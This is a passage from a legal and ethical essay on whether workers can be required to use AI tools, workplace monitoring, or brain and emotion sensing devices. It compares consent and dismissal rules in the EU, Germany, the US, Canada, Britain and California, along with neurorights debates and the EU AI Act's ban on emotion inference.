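Hospitals argue that clinicians who don't use a good tool can hurt people. Farouk, in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, wrote for the California Hospital Association that AI used appropriately, with clinicians at the forefront, saves lives by detecting cancer earlier and warning that a patient is getting worse. The Norwegian figures support this for inexperienced doctors, who found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in about one more patient in every thirteen with the software on. A trainee who switched it off to preserve her skills would leave some of those growths in place, in patients who never agreed to take that risk for her training.

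Workers may sometimes do better to follow the tool than to use their own judgment. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. Those with access did hardly any better than those with only their usual resources, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group. Either the doctors used the model badly or they trusted their own answers over its better ones. The result does not mean that GPT-4 could have replaced them, because the cases already included the relevant facts, and gathering those facts is a large part of a doctor's job. Later models are stronger, so ignoring their advice does more harm.

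A right to override is therefore valuable to patients only if clinicians use it well. Suppose a copilot is right on 95 files out of 100, and a handler overrides it on ten, correcting four of its five errors but spoiling six figures that were right. The number of correct files falls to 93. If she had corrected the same four errors and spoiled only two figures, it would have risen to 97. Her overrides improve the results when more than half of them are corrections, which she and her manager can find out only by checking how the cases turned out. This is a good reason to keep a record of overrides, but not to punish people for how many they make.

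The argument for requiring a tool is strongest where independent evidence shows that it improves results for people like the worker, and where a patient or claimant would be harmed if she refused to use it. This argument supports making her look at the tool's advice, but supports making her follow it only if her overrides turn out to do harm. On the Norwegian evidence, it would justify telling trainees to switch the software on, but gives little reason to insist that experienced doctors do.

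A clinic that took the Polish results seriously could require the software but have every doctor do some examinations without it to stay in practice. Patients in those examinations would run a slightly higher risk of a missed growth so that later patients would have a doctor who could manage when the software failed. The clinic would need to ask for the consent of the patients taking that risk as well.

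## When the law relies on an employee's individual consent

An employer can often carry on when staff won't click "I agree", whereas a clinic that needs a patient's consent has to stop if the patient refuses. In the European Union, the employer can usually cite its business needs instead of consent, and in most of the United States it can dismiss the people who refuse.

### Freely given consent in Europe

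The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, requires anyone who records, stores or scores personal data to have one of six legal bases. These include the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, and the "legitimate interests" of whoever wants the data.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the shared view of the EU's privacy regulators, treat consent as free only if the person has a real choice and can refuse or withdraw without detriment. This test is simpler than most theories of coercion because regulators need only establish that there was a penalty for refusing, not that it was wrongful. Dougherty would ask whether the claims handler had a legitimate complaint about the penalty.

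Recital 43 of the GDPR rules out consent where there is a clear imbalance between the person and whoever wants the data. Its main example is public authorities, and it does not mention employers. The European Data Protection Board extends the reasoning to employers because people who depend on an employer can rarely refuse without fearing the consequences. According to the text in DPO Centre's *Recital 43*, consent is also presumed not to be free if a contract depends on it unnecessarily, or if the person cannot consent separately to different uses of their data where that would be appropriate.

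The handler's click fails on every count. She can't log in without it, and the same click covers her keystrokes, screens, emails and calls.

The Board accepts that employees can consent freely in exceptional cases, when neither agreeing nor refusing has any adverse consequence. It gives the example of a film crew working in part of an office. Employees who don't want to appear in the background get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends. Refusing doesn't disadvantage them, because the employer can easily separate them from the people who agreed. Employees could also refuse a wellbeing app without disadvantage if managers never learned who had signed up. It is less clear whether losing a promotion to a colleague who uses an optional copilot would count as an adverse consequence.

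### What European employers use instead of consent

The Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, concluded in its 2017 opinion on data processing at work that consent "cannot and should not" be the legal basis for most such processing. Employers can rely on other legal bases. An employer can process bank details because it has a contract to pay wages, and salary records because tax law requires them. For monitoring, it will usually claim a legitimate interest, such as protecting customers' files.

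An employer relying on a legitimate interest must also choose a method that is necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive one that would work, and must tell staff what it is doing. The Working Party suggested limits such as keeping monitoring out of break rooms, leaving personal files and messages alone, and sampling instead of recording continuously. Under the GDPR, an employee can object for reasons particular to her situation, and the employer must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

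If the insurer has an office in Cologne, the GDPR governs the data created when a handler there uses the copilot, but it doesn't settle whether she must use it. The insurer probably wouldn't need her consent to log the recommendations she overrides, since it has to find the copilot's errors. Ranking staff by how many elementary questions they ask would be harder to justify.

The monitoring notice would be much harder to defend, because recording "all activity" continuously, including a message to her sister, goes beyond most of the Working Party's limits. The insurer could still record her claims calls and review a sample of them. A separate EU ban on inferring workers' emotions might also stop it from analysing her tone of voice.

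The handler therefore loses the power to say no, but the test protecting her doesn't depend on her bargaining position. A colleague with no savings gets the same protection as one with a standing job offer from a rival company. Unnecessary monitoring would be unlawful even with sincere consent, because the Board's guidelines apply the rule against excessive data collection whether or not people agree.

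The test's weakness is that the insurer applies it first, to its own plans, and she has to complain to a regulator or a court if the insurer gets it wrong. In Britain, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, the Information Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure in 2024 to stop scanning faces and fingerprints to record attendance. Identity cards would have worked, and Serco had not offered staff a clear alternative. By then it had collected scans from more than 2,000 employees.

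### Germany's signs of voluntary consent

Section 26(2) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act gives courts more detailed guidance. It requires them to consider how dependent the employee is and the circumstances in which she agreed. Under this section, her consent may be voluntary if she gains a legal or economic advantage, or if she and her employer pursue the same interest. The employer normally needs her consent in writing or electronically, and must tell her why it wants the data and that she can withdraw her consent.

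The German government's notes on the 2017 bill gave permission to use the firm's computers privately as an example of an advantage, and said that putting staff photographs on the intranet could serve a shared interest. The notes also warned that people are usually under more pressure before they sign an employment contract than afterwards. Nozick's test suggests the opposite, since it treats a headband requirement as an offer to an applicant and a threat to an employee. The drafters were considering how much people need the job, which Nozick's test leaves out.

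Neither sign would support treating the handler's click at the login screen as free consent. Keeping a job she already has is not a meaningful advantage, and she and the insurer don't share an interest in recording her private messages. The £500 that an insurer might pay volunteers to have their screens recorded is a harder case. It is plainly an economic advantage, but it could also put pressure on a handler who is behind with her rent. The Act treats an advantage only as evidence of free consent, so a court could still find that she had no real choice.

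The validity of section 26 has been uncertain since March 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a data law from the German state of Hesse. The court found that a general provision on employee data in that law did little more than repeat the GDPR, so it could not count as a special national rule. *Datenschutzrechtliche Zulässigkeit von Angaben zum Migrationshintergrund in Auswahlverfahren im öffentlichen Dienst* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, applies the ruling to the matching words on hiring in section 26(1). Most scholars think section 26(2) is still valid, because it describes voluntary consent in more detail than the GDPR does. A few doubt that its formal requirements make the processing transparent enough.

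If the doubters are right, the GDPR's own consent rules apply, and the handler is no worse off. Employers could also keep processing data after the general provision was lost, because it had repeated the GDPR's contract basis, which they could use instead. Germany has also drafted a separate employee data act, but it was not in force in August 2026, according to *Employee Data Protection (Beschäftigtendatenschutz)* (2026), a glossary entry from Leapsome, which sells software to personnel departments.

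### Staying in the job as acceptance in the United States

No general federal law makes American employers justify the data they collect about staff. The contract matters more, and an at-will employer can often change it just by announcing the change. In the Halliburton case, for example, the company's arbitration scheme applied to anyone still working there after 1 January 1998. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned that because either side could end the job at any time, the company could offer to continue it on new terms, which staff accepted by staying.

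Some courts have disagreed. ITT, a large manufacturer, had promised staff in Arizona that it would lay people off in reverse order of seniority, and later rewrote its handbook to drop the promise. In 1999 the Arizona Supreme Court refused to treat continued work as agreement to the change, because an employee would have had to resign to keep the right. That ruling helps someone whose employer has broken a promise much more than it helps a handler whose employer never promised her anything about software.

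In Ohio, the insurer doesn't need the handler's agreement to the copilot. It can dismiss her immediately if she refuses to use it, unless something else protects her, such as a union contract or a religious objection that the law requires her employer to accommodate. Federal labour law also protects employees who complain together about working conditions, so the insurer could not lawfully dismiss her for joining a petition against the copilot, though it could still dismiss her for refusing to use it.

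Her click on the monitoring notice does have a legal use, mainly for the insurer. Federal and Ohio law generally allow someone to record a phone call if one party to it consents, so the click helps the insurer defend its recordings of her calls. New York instead requires employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge the notice. An employee who signs confirms that she knows about the monitoring, which is more honest than asking her to pretend that she chose it.

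### Why duress claims usually fail

A worker who signed something only to keep her job can ask a court to set it aside for duress. Jonathan Harris, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, reviewed such cases in the Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal (2023). American courts ask whether the employer made an improper threat and, if so, what effect it had on the employee. These questions resemble Wertheimer's two conditions for coercion, but many courts judge the threat only by the employer's legal rights. They reason that an employer that may dismiss someone for no reason may also threaten to do so, and they find no duress.

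Courts traditionally asked whether an employer's threat had overcome the employee's free will. In 1981 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of contract law influence judges, replaced this test with the question of whether she had a "reasonable alternative". Many courts still use the old test, and employees usually lose under the new one too. In 2006 a court in Washington, D.C., found that a tenured professor who signed away legal claims after his university threatened to dismiss him could have used the faculty's dismissal procedures, gone to court or looked for another job.

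Duress claims also rarely succeed outside employment. Harris cites Grace Giesel's study of 88 state-court duress cases between 1996 and 2003. Judges ruled for the person claiming duress in nine, and only two of those rulings upheld a finding that duress had occurred. Strong claims may settle before a judge rules, so the true success rate could be higher, but a lawyer would not advise a handler to rely on a duress claim.

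The employees who win have usually faced a threat that was unlawful in itself. In 2016 a Louisiana court refused to enforce an agreement to repay training costs because the employer had threatened to withhold wages the worker had already earned. The same year, a federal court in Utah was unusually willing to consider a worker's poverty. She had given up her legal claims in return for severance pay, and said her family would have been homeless without the money. The judge accepted that someone in such need might have no reasonable alternative, if the threat was also improper.

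Harris wants every court to adopt the "reasonable alternative" test. The test is more realistic than asking about free will, but it wouldn't be enough to help the handler, because a court that considers dismissal a proper threat never gets to the question of her alternatives. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepts that a lawful threat can be wrongful, but not when the employer's arrangement serves "a practical business function". An insurer could easily show that a copilot serves such a function, and could show the same for call monitoring with a bit more effort.

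A successful duress claim lets a worker escape an agreement, so a court might release her from a promise to take disputes to arbitration. But it does not stop the insurer from asking for the same agreement again and dismissing her if she refuses.

### Paying for dismissal in Canada

Canadian employers generally cannot dismiss employees at will. Unless the contract validly provides otherwise, an employer that dismisses someone without cause must give her reasonable notice or pay her instead. Courts set the notice period by considering her age, length of service, kind of job and chances of finding a similar one. For a handler with twelve years' service, the notice period could be most of a year.

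An employee who objects to new terms can therefore be in a stronger position in Ontario than in Texas. Darrell Wronko's contract promised him two years' pay if his employer, Western Inventory Service, dismissed him. The company wanted to cut this to about 30 weeks, and he refused. It gave him two years' notice of the change, then told him it had no job for him unless he accepted. In 2008 the Ontario Court of Appeal treated this as dismissal and awarded him the two years' pay. The court added that the old terms continue if an employee clearly rejects a fundamental change and the employer lets him keep working without warning him that refusal will end the job.

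The change must be fundamental, and introducing new software normally isn't. If the handler still refuses to use the copilot after training and warnings, the insurer may have cause to dismiss her without notice, though Canadian courts ask whether such a severe response fits the misconduct. She has a better case if the copilot has taken over the decisions she was hired to make, because she could argue that the insurer had replaced her job and claim the notice pay. The insurer could still insist on the copilot if it was willing to pay her. Non-managerial staff in federally regulated industries, such as banking, have stronger protection after a year of employment, because an adjudicator can give them their jobs back if the dismissal was unjust.

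Canadian privacy law has also largely stopped relying on employees' consent. Federally regulated employers can collect the data they need to manage staff if they inform them, and Alberta and British Columbia have similar rules with a reasonableness test. Ontario has no general privacy law for private-sector employees. It requires employers with at least 25 staff to have a written policy on electronic monitoring, but it doesn't limit how much monitoring the policy can include. A handler in Toronto could therefore know exactly how the insurer recorded her and have little ground to object.

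### Giving reasons in Britain

A British employer must justify a dismissal as well as pay for it. Employees can claim unfair dismissal after two years in the job, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. The employer must show a potentially fair reason, such as conduct, capability, redundancy or another substantial reason. The tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as enough to dismiss.

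Tribunals ask whether dismissal fell within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer, not whether they would have dismissed the employee themselves. One reasonable insurer might move a handler who dislikes the copilot to other work, another might dismiss her, and both could win. The test favours employers, but they must still show that they investigated, listened to the employee and considered a milder response.

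In the tax officers' case of 1984, the court held that employees must adapt to new methods. The Leeds insurer would therefore probably win a case about the copilot if it had trained the handler, explained the requirement and warned her, but it would probably lose if it had dismissed her four days after sending her a login.

She has a better case against the monitoring. An employee only has to obey lawful and reasonable orders, and a notice that covers private messages may breach data protection law. If the insurer dismissed her for refusing to click, it would have to justify the notice. Her case might be weaker if she objected to the recording of claims calls, because the insurer has good reasons to record them.

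Britain has also restricted "fire and rehire", the practice of dismissing staff to impose new terms. A 2025 Act makes it much harder to do this over terms such as pay, hours and leave. It does not list AI tools or monitoring among the protected terms, so the handler would have to rely on the ordinary test of reasonableness. If she won, she would probably get compensation, because tribunals can order an employer to take someone back but rarely do.

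### California's limits on automated dismissal

California's SB 947 regulates how employers use AI scores but doesn't give staff a right to refuse the software that produces them. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), a release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it the first such law in the nation.

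The text of California's SB 947, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Such a system is software that uses AI, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that helps a manager decide or replaces the manager's decision. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) described the restriction more broadly, reporting that the new laws ban employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

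An employer can still rely *primarily* on a score if it does three things:

- It has a person corroborate the decision, and drops the score if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
- It tells the employee in writing, when it announces the decision, that it relied mainly on the system and that a person reviewed the result.
- It describes the data about her that the system used, if she asks.

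Suppose the monitoring assistant gives the handler a low score because it mishears her accent, and the insurer decides to dismiss her. A reviewer who listened to the calls would find the mistake. But the Act also lets the reviewer use the data behind the score, and if that data is the faulty transcripts, the score will appear correct. The earlier bill would have entitled her to a copy of a year of her data, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *Workplace artificial intelligence tools* (2026). Under the final Act she gets only a description, which may not be enough to find the error.

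Once someone shows that the insurer used an automated system in the decision, the insurer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act, and the penalty is $500 per violation. The Act doesn't define discipline, so it may not cover a poor review or a missed promotion.

None of this helps if she refuses to use the copilot. If she tells her manager that she won't use it and the manager dismisses her for what she said, no automated system made or recommended the decision. Even if a dashboard had flagged her for low use, the manager could corroborate the flag by asking her. The Act forbids retaliation against people who use their rights under it, but refusing a tool is not one of those rights. If she agrees to the monitoring, she keeps the protection against decisions based solely on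 its scores, because the Act has no exception for an individual employee's consent. Only a union agreement can waive that protection, and the agreement must provide its own protection from management by algorithm.

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written by lawyers who advise employers, recommends that employers list every tool that scores or ranks staff and document each human review. An insurer that did so could keep both the copilot and the monitoring.

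### The disclosure bill that failed

Another California bill, AB 1898, would have made employers tell workers about AI tools used to monitor them or to help make decisions about them. Employers would have had to give written notice 90 days before introducing a tool, covering its purpose, the data it collected, how long they would keep the data and any quotas it enforced. In the first version, employers also had to get each affected worker to sign that she had received and understood the notice, and could not use the tool until they had the signed notices back.

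The signature was meant to confirm receipt, not agreement, but a worker could have blocked the tool by refusing to sign. Local governments objected that one person could switch off a school's emergency alerts or the security cameras at an election office. The objection was serious because a security camera cannot record only the people in a corridor who agreed, whereas the film crew could move anyone who didn't want to appear. The labour committee suggested presuming, after 60 or 90 days, that workers had received the notice. Legislators removed the signature condition instead, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace artificial intelligence tools* (2026) explains.

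Business groups still opposed the bill because it could require notices about ordinary tools such as scheduling software. Newsom had vetoed a 2025 bill with similar provisions, criticizing its "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools. On 14 May 2026 the Assembly Appropriations Committee (2026) held AB 1898, ending its progress for the year. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) reports that the state's union federation plans to revive the proposal.

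A handler in California who received such a notice in the summer would have known, before she clicked in the autumn, what the monitoring assistant collected and who could see it. She still could not have refused the assistant without losing her job, but she would have had 90 days to apply to the other two insurers and ask what they recorded.

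## Laws on brain and emotion data at work

From 1 January 2027, employers in California may not use AI to collect data from an employee's nervous system or to infer her emotions, even if she consents. The UNESCO Recommendation instead lets workers decide whether to use brain devices and tries to make it safe for them to refuse. Both follow an older debate about whether people need special legal rights over their brains.

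### The argument over neurorights

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect mental privacy, mental integrity and freedom of thought. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno published an influential list of four in 2017. Cognitive liberty would let people choose whether to use or refuse neurotechnology. Mental privacy would keep others from reading brain information without permission. Mental integrity would protect people from harmful, unauthorised changes to their brain activity, and psychological continuity would protect their sense of being the same person over time.

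Only the first two matter much to the claims handler, because her headband records brain activity without altering it. Cognitive liberty would let her refuse the headband. If she wore it, mental privacy would still limit what the insurer could do with the signal.

In the same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste of Columbia University and a large group of colleagues proposed ethical priorities for neurotechnology. The Neurorights Foundation, which he helped to start, now campaigns for mental privacy, personal identity, free will, protection from bias, and fair access to mental augmentation. Fair access could be awkward for a worker who wants to abstain, because an employer that provided it by buying headbands for everyone would also make anyone who didn't wear one easier to notice.

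In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), Nita Farahany defends cognitive liberty as a right to self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences. She thinks governments and courts can establish it without a new treaty by updating how they interpret the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination.

Some critics think the new rights are unnecessary. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that supporters had not justified them properly, and that adding rights too freely weakens existing ones. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most countries have joined, already protects both privacy and freedom of thought. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity by name.

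It matters which right covers a brain signal, because the Covenant lets governments restrict privacy for a good enough reason but does not let them restrict freedom of thought. If a lorry driver's drowsiness counted as a thought, no amount of danger to other motorists could justify making him wear a cap that detects it. That seems the wrong result, and drowsiness is not what people usually mean by "thought", so it fits better under privacy. Freedom of thought would be a better fit for a device that could read the driver's opinion of his boss.

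Critics can ask why brain data should get special protection. If the worry is what an employer can infer, keystrokes and tone of voice deserve the same protection whenever they reveal as much. The best reply is probably that a worker can choose her words but not her brainwaves. But she can't fully control her heart rate or her pupils either, so this is a reason to protect a wider category than neural data.

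Andorno returned to the subject in 2023 with Ekaterina Muhl, in an article on whether employers have a right to monitor employees' minds. They weighed the employer's interests in safety and productivity against the employee's mental privacy. Treaties alone won't settle that conflict, because they mainly bind governments and the handler's dispute is with an insurer. Whether or not neurorights are new, legislators have to pass a statute that binds employers.

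Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it produces, going further than any other country. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from Emotiv, the company whose equipment SAP, Dell and JLL had tried in their offices. He accepted its terms but later complained about how it kept his brain data. Emotiv answered that it used anonymised data for research. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data, reasoning that research needed its own express consent. A handler who agreed to everything with a single click could make the same argument, but Girardi was a customer and did not risk losing a job by refusing.

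### What UNESCO asks of employers

The Recommendation asks for more than letting workers opt in and out. A guide published in January 2026 by three of UNESCO's national commissions summarises the paragraphs on work. Paragraph 124 asks governments to ensure that employers first consult workers and their collectives and decide with them whether to deploy the technology. Each worker then chooses whether to opt in. Deployment must also promote workers' health, well-being, privacy and safety, so a headband meant only to speed up claims would not meet this condition even if every worker wanted one.

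Under paragraphs 125 and 128, employers may not collect or use the data for illegitimate purposes, for purposes workers have not agreed to, or outside the workplace and working hours. They may not share it outside the business without the worker's explicit approval and a legal basis. The Recommendation also covers eye-tracking data, so these rules would still apply if the insurer replaced the headband with a camera.

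Requiring agreement from both the group and the individual deals with two separate complaints. In Cohen's locked-room example, each of forty people is free to leave, but they can't all go. A decision by the whole staff deals with that problem. The individual opt-in protects a handler who doesn't want the headbands her colleagues vote for.

The guide mentions that fatigue monitoring could make truck drivers and machine operators safer, but it describes the voluntary rule without a safety exception. Taken literally, the rule would let a mine offer its drivers a fatigue cap but not require them to wear one. Although the Recommendation relies on consent, it is stricter in this respect than some bans. The Recommendation is non-binding, though (UN News, 2025), so it protects the handler only where a legislature acts on it.

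### American neural data laws that stop at the office door

Several American states have added neural data to their privacy laws since 2024, and most of these laws rely on consent. Colorado, the first, requires companies to get consent before they process sensitive data, which now includes neural data used or intended to be used to identify a person. Connecticut's version took effect in July 2026.

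Both states define a "consumer" in a way that leaves out people acting as employees. If the claims handler lived in Denver and bought brain-sensing headphones for herself, she could have rights over the data the manufacturer collected at home, but the same Act would give her no rights against an employer that gave her a headband. Because of this exclusion, the legislature did not have to decide whether consent at work is freely given.

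According to the bill analyses in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), California's privacy act has since January 2023 given employees of larger for-profit companies, including any with more than $25 million in annual revenue, the right to see, correct and delete data that their employer holds about them. Since 2025 the act has also counted neural data as sensitive, which lets people tell a company to use it only for certain necessary purposes.

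Under this act, the insurer could collect the signal without asking for consent, and the handler would have to write to her employer afterwards to restrict it. The act does not cover government offices or small firms. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, cited this gap when it supported a ban that would cover them.

### Europe's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for consent. It applies to companies that sell a system for this purpose and to employers that use one. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

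The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, but its guidelines do not bind courts. The handler's monitoring assistant analyses both the words and the tone of her calls. In Cologne, the insurer could not use her tone to judge whether she was irritated. Software that looked for irritation in a transcript of the same call could reach the same conclusion without falling under the ban, though data protection law would still apply. Britain has no equivalent ban, so the handler in Leeds depends on data protection law for protection against both kinds of analysis.

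The Act's introductory text distinguishes emotions, such as anger or shame, from physical states, such as pain or fatigue. For example, systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents fall outside the definition. A haulage firm in Hamburg therefore does not need the safety exception to use a cap that detects fatigue, though it must still justify the cap under the GDPR.

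Attention is harder to classify, because it is neither clearly an emotion nor clearly a physical state. The Commission gives the example of a school that uses emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest and attention, which it treats as banned. If a court followed that example, the insurer's headband would probably be unlawful too. The Commission also does not accept general monitoring of stress at work as a medical or safety use, which would weaken any argument that the headband protects handlers from burnout.

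### What California's AB 1883 bans

California's law, Assembly Bill 1883, bans only two uses of AI in workplace surveillance. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not monitor employees with a surveillance tool that uses AI to recognise, infer or predict someone's emotional state, or to collect neural data. Neural data means information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, "not inferred from nonneural information". The law has no exception for employees who consent to either use.

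The ban on inferring emotions will probably affect more people than the ban on brain data, because employers already use software in offices to infer emotions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) quotes the state's union federation on a Verint product that monitored call-centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana to check that they sounded happy and receptive. The product also reported to supervisors which workers had needed the most prompting.

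The law would still allow other parts of the handler's monitoring, such as counting how often she says "thank you", because this doesn't involve inferring her feelings. The law does not define an emotional state, so a judge might have to decide whether concentration or stress is one. An earlier draft covered any tool "capable" of inferring emotions, but legislators dropped that word in August, so an insurer may now keep software that can infer emotions if it doesn't use that feature. The handler would have no easy way to check whether the feature was switched on.

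Earlier versions of the bill were much broader. They also barred employers from drawing conclusions from the way staff walk, using facial recognition to discipline them, or using surveillance to infer that they were engaging in protected activity, such as organising a union. Employers objected that a security camera can't turn itself off during a strike. Legislators removed these parts, and the final vote in the Assembly was 56 to 8. Some of the practices the removed parts would have banned may threaten workers more than EEG headbands do, since few offices use headbands but nearly all use email, which employers can monitor.

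A law against a rare practice can still be worth passing, because employers will fight to keep a device once they have built shifts or promotions around it. Few Californian employers had a reason to defend office headbands in 2026. But the law leaves the common kinds of monitoring to weaker rules, including those on automated dismissal that begin in July 2027.

### A fatigue cap under the safety clause

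The law is unclear about whether the ban applies to safety devices, such as EEG caps for mine drivers. It still allows employers to use surveillance technology "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban.

On a broad reading, the clause gives two separate permissions. An employer may use any tool to ensure safety, and may use a tool for other purposes if it does not collect neural data or infer emotions. The mine could then require the EEG caps. On a narrow reading, the condition about neural data and emotions applies to both permissions, so the mine could not use the caps even for safety, because they collect neural data.

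Grammar slightly favours the broad reading, because the comma separates safety from what follows. Courts also try to give every phrase some effect, and on the narrow reading the clause only lets employers do what the law doesn't forbid. Another argument for the broad reading is that an earlier version allowed safety tools only if they contained no AI that drew inferences from neural data, and legislators deleted that condition.

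But they may have deleted it to tidy up. The same round of amendments reduced the ban from a long list to two items, and "the specifications" may have replaced a list that no longer matched. The analysis written for the Assembly's final vote, which CalMatters reproduces, lists the Senate's changes. It doesn't mention any new freedom to monitor brains for safety, which would have been a large concession to leave out. In April the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had used SmartCap, the miners' fatigue cap, as its example of neural data collection at work, and had read the clause narrowly. California's courts also tend to interpret labour laws in favour of workers.

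Commentators describe the clause differently. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reads it narrowly, saying employers may use safety tools only if they fall outside the prohibited specifications. The trade publication HR Dive reported that the law would permit "the use of such tools to ensure safety", without that condition, although "such tools" could mean surveillance tools in general. The narrow reading seems somewhat stronger given the legislative record, but no court has ruled on it. A cautious mine would ask the Labor Commissioner before buying caps.

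The drivers' wishes don't affect what the mine may do under either reading. The mine can require the cap under the broad reading and, under employment at will, dismiss a driver who refuses. Under the narrow reading, it cannot provide the cap even to a driver who wants one. In both cases, the mine could probably still use cameras that watch for closing eyelids or software that looks for signs of drowsiness in how a truck moves, since neither measures the nervous system directly and fatigue is probably not an emotion.

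The rules treat three uses quite differently. The table covers only these rules, and an employer in the EU would also have to comply with the GDPR.

| Rule | Fatigue cap that a mine requires | Attention headband that a handler agrees to wear | Software that infers her emotions from her voice, with her agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Not allowed, since drivers may refuse | Allowed if the staff also agree and it benefits them | Allowed for legitimate purposes she agreed to |
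| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Allowed | Probably banned | Banned |
| AB 1883, narrow reading | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| AB 1883, broad reading | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

### The $500 penalty and the defence exemption

An employer that breaks the California law faces a penalty of up to $500 per violation. Barnes & Thornburg points out that the total depends on what counts as one violation. If the insurer put headbands on 400 handlers in California and the state counted one violation per handler, the maximum penalty would be $200,000. If the state counted one violation per handler for each of 220 working days, the maximum would be $44 million. An insurer might accept the smaller penalty as a business expense, but not the larger one.

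The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and may ask a court to stop the monitoring and award punitive damages. Legislators removed a provision that let workers sue directly, but left in a sentence that lists employees among those who may recover the penalty. A separate California statute also lets workers sue for some labour penalties on the state's behalf. The handler may therefore be able to sue, but she would need a lawyer to find out.

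The law protects employees of public and private employers. Legislators removed independent contractors from it in August after business groups objected, so it doesn't cover self-employed lorry drivers, who might be more likely candidates for a fatigue cap than office workers.

Another exemption covers aircraft development and defence, space and national security products, but only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. A company that makes drones could not monitor its engineers' brainwaves just to get more work from them.

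### Lie detectors, medical tests and microchips

Before California's legislators acted, Congress had already stopped most private employers from relying on consent to an intrusive test. In the 1980s American employers gave lie detector tests to roughly two million people a year, many of them job applicants who could refuse only by giving up the job. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stopped most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a test. Workers cannot waive its protection by contract, except when they settle a complaint under the Act. The Act also covers any similar device used to judge honesty, which would probably include an EEG headband marketed as a lie detector.

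The exceptions in the 1988 Act are clearer than California's safety clause. The Act doesn't cover government employers, and it lets some security firms and drug companies test certain applicants. Other private employers may ask an employee to take a test when they are investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, and reasonably suspect her. The employee can refuse, and the employer can't dismiss her for refusing without other evidence against her. The Act originally allowed penalties of up to $10,000 and let workers sue, so it was a stronger deterrent than a single $500 penalty.

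Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, an employer may not require a medical examination before offering someone a job. It may require one of current employees only if the examination is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In December 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Act, said that wearable devices that carry out diagnostic tests, such as EEGs, may count as medical examinations. A mine has a reasonable chance of showing necessity for drivers of 200-ton trucks. The insurer would find it much harder to show necessity for people who sit at desks, so the handler in Ohio may have some protection against the headband even though her state has no neural data law.

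The same Act permits voluntary medical examinations as part of a health programme, which led to a dispute over how much pressure is compatible with consent. In 2016 the commission decided that a programme was still voluntary if the incentive to join was worth no more than 30% of the cost of an employee's own health insurance. AARP, which represents older Americans, sued. In 2017 a federal judge held that the commission had not properly explained why employees facing an incentive that large had a real choice, and later threw out that part of the rules. An insurer that offered headbands under a "wellness" programme with a large bonus could face the same objection.

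Laws on implanted microchips forbid employers only from requiring them. Wisconsin passed such a ban in 2006, and Washington joined about a dozen other states with similar bans in 2026. In 2017 a Wisconsin company, Three Square Market, offered its staff a chip under the skin that could open doors and pay for snacks, and about 50 of them accepted. The law allowed this, and there was little reason to forbid it. A chip that opens doors doesn't show a manager how well someone does her job, so refusing one doesn't make her look worse.

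### Paternalism and the colleague who refuses

Suppose the insurer offers ten handlers headbands that score attention, promises not to punish anyone who refuses, and lets a manager see the scores when choosing whom to promote. The scores would give the manager information about the handlers' attention, or appear to. They run from 1 to 10, with one handler at each level, and each handler knows her own likely score. Before anyone volunteers, the manager assumes that each handler is average, at 5.5.

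The five who would score 6 or more look better with a headband, so they volunteer. The manager can now work out that the other five average 3, so the handlers who would score 4 and 5 volunteer too. That leaves three with an average of 2, so the one who would score 3 joins. The last two average 1.5, so the handler who would score 2 also joins. Only the least attentive handler still refuses, and the manager can infer her score from her refusal. Economists call this process unravelling, and because of it the opt-in protected no one, even though the insurer kept its promise.

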